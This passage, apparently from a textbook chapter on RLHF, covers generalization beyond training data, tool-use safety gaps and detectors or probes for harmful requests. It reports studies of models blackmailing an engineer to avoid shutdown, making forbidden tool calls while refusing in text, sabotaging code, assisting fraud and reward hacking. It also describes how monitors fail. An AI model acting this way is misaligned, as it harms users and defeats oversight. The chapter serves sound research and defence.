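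An error of 0.21 or 0.25 outside the training domain is still large, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes gives high confidence to several contradictory answers. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar limit in 2022, when they trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it could answer a question. After training on trivia alone, the AUROC of its predictions was 0.86 on trivia but 0.61 on a test of completing passages from stories. Adding that test and two others to the training data raised the AUROC on story passages to 0.85. A team that wants reliable confidence estimates on medical or legal questions should therefore include such questions in calibration training and test on them separately.

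*RL-ARC* (2026), a recent successor for reasoning models, builds on the same combination of correctness and Brier score. The combined reward also needs a way to check each answer, which is available for mathematics and short factual questions but not for most of what an assistant writes. Sahoo suggests using agreement between sampled answers as a substitute, but preference training can raise that agreement without making the answers more accurate.

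## How the trained assistant behaves in situations its training did not cover

Confidence estimates learned on trivia work less well on other subjects, and the same can happen to anything else an assistant learns in preference training. Users write in languages and set tasks that the training prompts didn't include, and they hold longer conversations. An assistant trained with an accurate preference model may still handle these inputs badly.

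### Why an accurate preference model isn't enough

During reinforcement learning, the preference model scores only answers to the training prompts. Once training ends, the policy answers new prompts without it. The preference model may judge answers to an unfamiliar kind of prompt just as well, but that ability won't help the policy if training included no such prompts.

The reward can't distinguish between policies that behave the same on the training prompts. Suppose those prompts are all chat questions, and two policies answer every one identically. If both are later given access to a company's email system and asked to send harmful messages, one could refuse while the other sends them. The KL penalty doesn't separate the two policies either, because it is also computed on the training prompts.

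More training data helps only if it is varied enough. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified case in which the reward is a linear function of an answer's features. They prove an upper bound on the policy's generalization error that is proportional to 1/√n for n training examples, so four times as many examples halve the bound. But the proof requires the training data to cover the key features. If no training prompt involves tools, this result gives no reason to expect that more chat prompts will make the policy safe when it uses tools.

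### News articles and multi-step instructions

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA. The first was trained to imitate good answers, the second applied best-of-16 sampling to the first, and the third was trained by reinforcement learning with PPO. GPT-4 judged how often each version's answers beat reference answers.

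In the first task, models trained to summarize Reddit posts had to summarize news articles. All three methods did worse on the news, by similar amounts. Best-of-16 sampling still did best, followed by the RLHF policy and then imitation. The preference model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%, and people also agree less often about news summaries, so the preference model may not have become worse at judging summaries. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the whole drop for best-of-16 came from the model that wrote the summaries.

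The second task was following instructions, and the RLHF policy gave the best answers on every test. On AlpacaEval, which collects requests from several other datasets, the performance of all three versions again fell by about the same amount. On the hardest test, which used instructions with several linked steps, the RLHF policy's performance fell much less than that of the version trained by imitation.

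The evidence from the news articles depends heavily on GPT-4's judgments. To check them, two people judged summaries of 25 items from each test set. On the news articles, GPT-4 rated the RLHF policy's summaries above the reference 24% of the time and the imitation model's 8% of the time, while the people preferred each model's summaries 30% of the time. This check doesn't confirm the main result, but 25 articles are too few to overturn it.

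### From conversation to code

Bai and colleagues' 2022 experiment with code models tested a task further from the training data. Preference training on conversations improved the large models and harmed the small ones. The researchers had not asked the crowdworkers to test coding, and most of the workers probably lacked the expertise.

Preference training makes a model's answers less varied, which can improve its first attempt but make it less likely to find rarer solutions. To check for this, the team had the 52-billion-parameter models write up to 100 programs for each problem and counted a problem as solved if any program passed its tests. They tried ten sampling settings for each model and used the best. The RLHF model stayed ahead from one attempt to 100, so its first attempts had improved without a loss of rarer solutions.

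The benefit disappeared when the prompt contained buggy code, which usually leads a model to write worse code. In that test, the RLHF model did not outperform the original at any sampling setting. Bai and colleagues presume that training had made the model better at following instructions in general. If so, the improvement didn't extend to writing good code after bad examples.

A change of prompts can also alter which assistant people prefer. In conversations composed by professional writers, crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless assistant's replies to the writers' own 56% of the time, and the helpfulness-only assistant's replies 51% of the time. This ranking didn't match the team's other comparisons. The researchers suspected this was because the writers' prompts differed from what crowdworkers usually ask.

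### Less varied answers

Preference training also makes an assistant's answers more alike. Variety can be low within one prompt, as when a user asks sixteen times for a café name and gets "The Cosy Bean" fourteen times, or across prompts, as when a wedding toast, a complaint and a bedtime story all have the same cheerful tone.

Kirk and colleagues measured how varied summaries were within a single post and across posts, using 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They counted distinct phrases, compared meanings with a separate language model, and checked how often the summaries contradicted one another. The RLHF policy's summaries of a single post were much less varied in phrasing and meaning than the imitation model's. The difference was smaller across posts, and the rate of contradictions hardly differed between the models.

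The preference model alone can't explain the loss of variety across posts, because best-of-16 used the same preference model and was about as varied as imitation or more so. Kirk and colleagues also tried KL penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 1, and higher values gave worse and less varied summaries. This is surprising, because the penalty should keep the policy closer to the more varied starting model. The paper doesn't explain the result.

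The finding may not apply to every task. In initial tests on instruction following, the researchers saw no meaningful difference in variety, though they suspected that their measures work poorly on long answers. Imitation training also affects variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that its effect differs from that of reward-based training, depending on whether variety is measured in the probabilities of single tokens or in whole answers.

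### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

An assistant that can call tools, such as programs that transfer money or retrieve medical records, can do harm without writing a harmful sentence. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them when they can call tools. They wrote 384 matched sets of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave them to five open models. Each set had a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. Simple programs checked every tool call for forbidden actions.

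The table shows the results with tools but without added pressure. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from its other figures.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
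| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat predicted safer behaviour with tools, though only weakly for Qwen3-14B. Command R looks safest partly because it seldom used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. On harmless requests it called a tool only 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama.

The wording of the system prompt strongly affected some models. On requests the models refused in chat, adding safety reminders to a neutral prompt reduced unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral.

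Gupta and colleagues also compared the models' hidden states on harmful and harmless chat prompts and took the average difference as a refusal signal. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model. In most of these cases, the model stopped calling tools rather than finding a safe way to use them.

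The experiment changed the wording of the prompts as well as the presence of tools. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the other prompts named specific tools to use, so part of the gap could come from the wording. The experiment also didn't compare models before and after preference training, so it can't show that this training caused the gap.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) addressed the question of wording with prompts that described a goal without naming a tool. It tested six more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs. In some runs, a model made a forbidden tool call while refusing in its written reply. Even when the system prompt told models to check whether each call was authorized, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of the adversarial runs with that prompt.

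Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final reply, after all the tool calls had finished. A model that opened confidential records and then declined to reveal them would count as both refusing and breaking the rules. Opening the records may still be a serious breach, but it differs from refusing a request while sending the records to a stranger. Blocking forbidden calls reduced the amount of private data in the models' replies but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted those calls.

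### What Anthropic concluded about Claude 4

Anthropic has attributed one such gap to its own preference training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how models from several companies, including the Claude 4 family, had sometimes taken seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

*Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's shorter post on the same work, says that nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training used ordinary chat data for RLHF, with no tool use. It says this had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but not for agents, which carry out tasks with tools. When Anthropic repeated a reduced version of the training on a smaller model, the rate of misconduct in agent scenarios fell slightly and levelled off early. So in that rerun, preference training did not create the misconduct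 but largely failed to remove it. This is a developer's account of its own models, though an unflattering one.

The problem remained in July 2026. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting as autonomous agents. Such case studies show that the behaviour is possible but can't show how common it is.

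### When a bad habit spreads

Unwanted behaviour learned in training can also spread to other situations. In reward hacking, a policy earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a simple open-source environment that encourages this. Models that learned to exploit it also behaved worse in separate tests of misalignment, which independently confirmed an earlier finding.

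Fixing the environment so that the exploit no longer worked reduced the spread of misconduct. So did inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that learning to use it needn't teach the model to misbehave more generally. Training the model beforehand on synthetic documents did not prevent the spread. Each result averages four or five training runs, but the error bars pool test samples across runs, so they may understate how much results vary between runs.

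Synthetic documents worked better for Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents discussing a model spec, a description of how the assistant should behave. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. This is direct evidence that the alignment data alone don't determine how a model behaves in new situations. The method also substantially reduced misconduct by agents. The results may differ from those of *Shallow Beliefs* because the documents in that paper could teach a new association but couldn't override an existing one.

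The pretraining data may matter for the same reason. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the hypothesis that a model trained on many depictions of misbehaving AI learns to behave that way.

Developers can also widen the range of situations used in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios chosen to develop beneficial traits. They report that the models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Because the training targeted these traits, the result doesn't show how far ordinary preference training carries over to unfamiliar situations.

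### A test plan

A team can find out which trained behaviors carry over to new situations by taking a few hundred chat requests like those used in training and changing one condition at a time.

| Condition | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing, apart from a fresh sample | Everything |
| Subject | The topic moves to a field absent from training | Language, length and type of request |
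| Language | A fluent speaker translates the request | Its meaning |
| Length | Twenty ordinary turns come before the request | The request itself |
| Tools available | The assistant gets a list of tools | The wording of the request |
| Tools requested | The request names a tool | The list of tools |
| System prompt | It encourages tool use, or adds a safety reminder | The request and the tools |

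The repeat is necessary because an assistant that refuses a request once may comply the next time, even in the same setting. Gupta and colleagues compared one chat answer with one tool run for each request, so some of the gap they found could come from this variation. Their design also changed more than one thing at once, which the two separate rows for tools avoid.

About half the requests should be harmless, because otherwise an assistant that never uses its tools would look perfectly safe. All the tools should be simulated. The team should record separately whether the assistant gave unsafe advice, attempted an unsafe call that a safeguard blocked, or changed something it shouldn't have. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same three categories.

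Using the same requests in every condition makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that, among 300 harmful requests, a change makes 10% of the answers go from safe to unsafe and 4% go the other way. The net increase of 6 points has a standard error of about 2.1 points. With two unrelated sets of 300 requests, a rise in the unsafe rate from 20% to 26% would have a standard error of about 3.4 points and could easily be chance.

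To learn whether preference training caused a gap between chat and tool use, the team should run the same tests on the model from just before that training, provided it can already use tools. In a hypothetical example, the rate of unsafe behaviour falls from 40% to 10% in chat and from 50% to 35% with tools. Preference training then helped in both settings, but the drop in percentage points was only half as large with tools, so the next round of comparisons should include tasks with tools.

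## Detecting unusual and harmful requests

A team can't test an assistant on every kind of request, but it can add a detector that checks each one and lets the system refuse it or examine it more closely. Most such detectors learn from examples of harmful requests. In 2022, Bai and colleagues tried one that learned only how the network represents ordinary requests, then flagged requests whose representations were far from those. Because this method needs no harmful examples, it can in principle catch kinds of harm that nobody anticipated. It could also restrict a product to a narrow purpose, for example by helping a coding assistant avoid other topics.

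### Measuring how unusual a request is

The detector uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that every layer of the network produces. It works in four steps:

1. Run many ordinary requests through the model and record their hidden states at one layer.
2. Compute the mean μ of these hidden states and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
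3. For a new request with hidden state x, compute the Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which takes this variation into account.
4. Compute the distance again using only the variances, as if the numbers were unrelated, and subtract it from the first.

The first three steps follow earlier work. Bai and colleagues added the fourth, and called the result the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance:

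score = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ_diag is the covariance matrix with everything except the variances set to zero.

In an invented example, the hidden state has only two numbers. One rises with the request's length and the other with its level of detail. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because long requests tend to be detailed. For a request at (a, b), the first distance is (a² − 1.8ab + b²)/0.19 and the second is a² + b².

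| Request | Hidden state | Mahalanobis distance | Distance from variances alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and detailed | (1, 1) | 1.05 | 2 | −0.95 |
| Long but vague | (1, −1) | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Very long and very detailed | (3, 3) | 9.47 | 18 | −8.53 |

The first two requests are equally far from the centre, but only the second combines the numbers in an unusual way. The subtraction removes the part of the distance that comes from individual numbers being large. Over the ordinary requests used to fit the detector, each distance has an average equal to the number of dimensions, so the average score is zero.

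The last row shows a drawback of the new score. The very long, very detailed request is fairly unusual by the plain Mahalanobis distance, but the most ordinary of the three by the new score. Still, the new score did better than the plain distance at every layer and model size that Bai and colleagues tested.

### Results with and without harmful examples

The researchers fitted the detector to requests from their helpfulness data. They then tested whether it gave higher scores to requests from the harmlessness task, in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke bad behaviour. Detection was better with larger models, and their middle layers worked best. The highest AUROC across all layers and model sizes was about 0.85, so the detector scored a random harmful request above a random ordinary one about 85% of the time. A team without any harmful examples couldn't compare layers and sizes to find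 that best result.

Bai and colleagues also gave the detector a few harmful examples. They kept the language model fixed and trained a linear classifier on its hidden states. Like the last layer of a preference model, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the hidden-state values, but then converts the sum into a probability that the request is harmful.

The researchers trained the classifier on all the ordinary requests and enough copies of the harmful ones to make the two groups the same size. With 40,000 ordinary requests and ten harmful ones, for example, each harmful request would appear 4,000 times. Without the copies, a classifier could be right 99.98% of the time by calling every request ordinary.

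| Model | Harmful examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 52 billion parameters | None | About 0.85 |
| 52 billion parameters | 10 | 0.94 ± 0.02 |
| 13 million parameters | 10 | 0.86 ± 0.01 |

A model 4,000 times smaller did as well with ten examples as the largest model did with none. The ranges are standard deviations over five random choices of examples.

The ten examples came from the same crowdworker task as the test requests, so the classifier could learn whatever those requests had in common. It might do worse on other kinds of harm. The distance score was less accurate on this test but doesn't depend on which harmful examples a team has.

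More recent work supports training on all the ordinary examples when harmful ones are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained similar classifiers to detect spam and dishonest answers. When they had only one to ten target examples, using many ordinary examples raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average over using equal numbers of each. With 50 to 150 target examples, the advantage nearly disappeared.

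They also had a language model write new spam messages based on the real ones. Doubling the examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real messages, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made detection worse, apparently because the classifiers learned the language model's style. Larger models tended to need fewer examples. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, as the researchers point out, so subtler kinds of misbehaviour may need more examples.

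### How base rates affect false alarms

A detector's AUROC doesn't depend on how common harmful requests are, but its precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, does. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and a detector catches 85% of them while flagging 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, it flags 85 of the 100 harmful ones and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 85 of the 1,075 flagged requests, about 8%, are harmful. If the system refused every flagged request, it would refuse nearly twelve harmless requests for each harmful one.

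Test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful requests. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compiled a benchmark of 105,000 inputs, 47% of them malicious. With that mixture, 88% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

A stricter threshold for flagging requests reduces false alarms but misses more harmful requests. The next table shows this trade-off for two detectors when 1% of requests are harmful. It assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, though real scores may not.

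| Harmless requests flagged | AUROC 0.85: harmful requests caught | AUROC 0.85: flags that are right | AUROC 0.94: harmful requests caught | AUROC 0.94: flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 5% | 82% | 8% |
| 1% | 19% | 16% | 45% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 34% | 19% | 65% |

Under this assumption, either of the 2022 detectors for the largest model, if used alone to block requests, would miss most of the harmful ones or refuse many harmless ones. A developer therefore needs to know how many harmful requests a detector catches at a false-alarm rate that users would tolerate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 may be relying on shortcuts rather than identifying malicious content.

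### Unusual requests are often harmless

Bai and colleagues acknowledged that their method separates helpfulness data from everything else, which includes more than harmful requests. A question about a rare bee disease may be unlike anything in the training data and still be harmless, while a request for help with a scam may look like an everyday request for help with an email.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue that unusualness is still a good guide to harm, because prompts designed to exploit a model's weaknesses must depart from natural language. They built a detector from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. The detector uses three separate networks to represent each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, then checks how closely the safe prompts surround each new prompt.

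When set to catch 95% of the items in OffensEval, a collection of offensive language, the detector flagged only 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. However, the safe prompts came from the same kinds of instruction data that the detector had learned from, so some of its success may come from telling the two sources apart. A stricter test would include harmless text from the same source as the offensive text. The researchers do report 75% fewer false refusals than traditional methods on OR-Bench, which suggests that the detector isn't simply flagging everything unusual.

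The argument is weakest when harmful and legitimate requests concern the same subject. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble common and valuable questions about defending against them. In such cases, we can't tell what the user intends from how much the request differs from ordinary ones.

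### Deciding when to withhold an answer

Distance can also help predict whether a model will answer well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses it to decide when a summarization or translation model should withhold its output, an approach called selective generation. The method computes a text's Mahalanobis distance to the training data and subtracts its distance to a broad sample of web text. The result is positive when the text is closer to the web sample than to the training data. Unlike the simplified version, this method requires a second dataset.

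A summarization model trained on BBC articles sometimes produced the summary "All images are copyrighted" when given articles from CNN. The relative distance, applied to the summaries, detected articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with an AUROC of 0.96. Perplexity, a more obvious warning sign because it is high when the model gives its own output a low probability, was worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.42.

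Unfamiliar text doesn't always lead to poor output. None of the methods reliably distinguished legal documents from the translation model's training data (the best AUROC was 0.51). But the model translated those documents well, so withholding the translations would have been a mistake.

Ren and colleagues found that perplexity and distance worked best together. They ranked outputs from 0 to 100 on each measure, added the two ranks, and withheld the outputs with the highest totals. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar articles, the rank correlation with people's ratings of the summaries was 0.30 for perplexity, 0.39 for distance and 0.42 for the two combined. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.42 means the combined score and the raters put two random summaries in the same order about 71% of the time. The combined score is useful for withholding the worst outputs, but it still misjudges many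 individual ones.

### Probes in deployed systems

A classifier trained on a model's hidden states, like the one Bai and colleagues used, is now usually called an activation probe. Google has deployed probes to detect misuse of Gemini, and Anthropic has tested them on live traffic. Probes add little computation because the assistant computes its hidden states anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

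Anthropic's earlier system used separate language models to screen conversations. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and increased the cost of running the assistant by 23.7%. The newer system, designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, has two stages. A probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's score.

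Cunningham and colleagues tested this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month from December 2025, running it alongside the live service. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The false-alarm rate therefore can't be much above 0.05%, but the trial doesn't show how many of the flags were right or how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

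The paper contrasts the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but its own measurements suggest a smaller improvement:

| Anthropic system | Computing cost relative to the earlier generation | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One large classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
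| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The final design refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it, but its clearest advantage is that it needs less computation. It also had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, though that rate is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. Combining a probe with a classifier probably helps because their mistakes are less alike than those of two classifiers.

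Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify the same requests.

| Error | Simple linear probe | Probe selected by the researchers | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary coding request | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
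| Misses a short harmful request | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

The selected probe performed nearly as well overall as the language model with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Very long inputs were the main difficulty. The simple probe averages its scores over the whole input, so a short relevant passage hardly affects the result. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed only 3% of harmful requests in long inputs, although the researchers had trained it on short inputs. Training a probe directly on long inputs took 22 times as much compute.

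Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds by counting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. Even so, most flags from a probe used alone will be wrong if harmful requests are rare enough. With the error rates in the table, 57% of the selected probe's flags would be right if 1% of requests were harmful and the rest were ordinary coding requests. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, about 1% of its flags would be right.

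The researchers therefore tested a system that accepts requests with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends those in between to the language model. A version using Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. They acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defences.

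### After the model changes

A probe depends on the hidden states of one model, so another round of RLHF can change its scores. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1% of them. If an update raises every request's score by half a standard deviation, the threshold will flag about 3.4% of harmless requests. AUROC won't show this increase, because it depends only on the order of the scores, which hasn't changed.

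*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compared ways to detect this problem. Checks on the ranking missed most of the damaging updates. A general test for changes in the hidden states caught most of them but also flagged about half of the harmless updates. Measuring the false-alarm rate on trusted harmless prompts at the existing threshold caught most of the damaging updates. Resetting the threshold on such prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target.

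Training a model into an assistant doesn't always cause a large shift. When the same paper applied a probe from the text predictor Qwen2.5-7B to its assistant version, the false-alarm rate stayed within a factor of two of its earlier value. A team can't assume this for its own model, but it can check using only a set of harmless prompts.

### Inputs that the preference model can't judge

A classifier or preference model can also receive inputs that it can't judge reliably. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a safety classifier that checks for such inputs by measuring each input's Mahalanobis distance from the average safe example and the average unsafe example in its training data. If the smaller distance is above a threshold, the system flags the input as unfamiliar. With a threshold of 5, for example, it would flag an input at distances of 8 and 9 but not one at 3 and 9.

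LeVine and colleagues, who found that preference models become less accurate on unfamiliar text, also tested a way to detect it. They used an energy score, which requires only the preference scores of the two answers:

energy = −log[exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))]

The energy is high when both preference scores are low. For example, scores of 3 and 2 give an energy of −3.3, and scores of −1 and −2 give 0.7. The method comes from image and text classifiers, whose raw outputs tend to be larger for inputs that resemble the training examples.

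LeVine and colleagues tested the detector on English summaries and their machine translations. The last column shows how many familiar pairs it flagged when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| What was translated | AUROC | Familiar pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts | 0.63 | 72% |
| The answers | 0.73 | 71% |
| Both | 0.77 | 60% |

Translated answers were easier to detect than translated prompts. They also reduce accuracy more, so the detector works somewhat better where a team needs it more. But it also flags most familiar pairs, so it is of little practical use.

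The energy score also has a weakness, because it depends on the arbitrary zero point of the preference scores. The two pairs of scores above both have a gap of 1, so they predict the same preference. The pair with the higher energy may be unfamiliar or may consist of two poor answers to a familiar question.

LeVine and colleagues chose the energy score partly because outsiders often can't see a preference model's hidden states or training data. A team that trains its own model has both, so it could measure how far each new answer's hidden state lies from those of the answers in its training comparisons. During reinforcement learning, it could ask people to compare a sample of the most distant answers. Their labels would show whether the preference model had misjudged those answers, which distance alone wouldn't show. LeVine and colleagues didn't test this approach.
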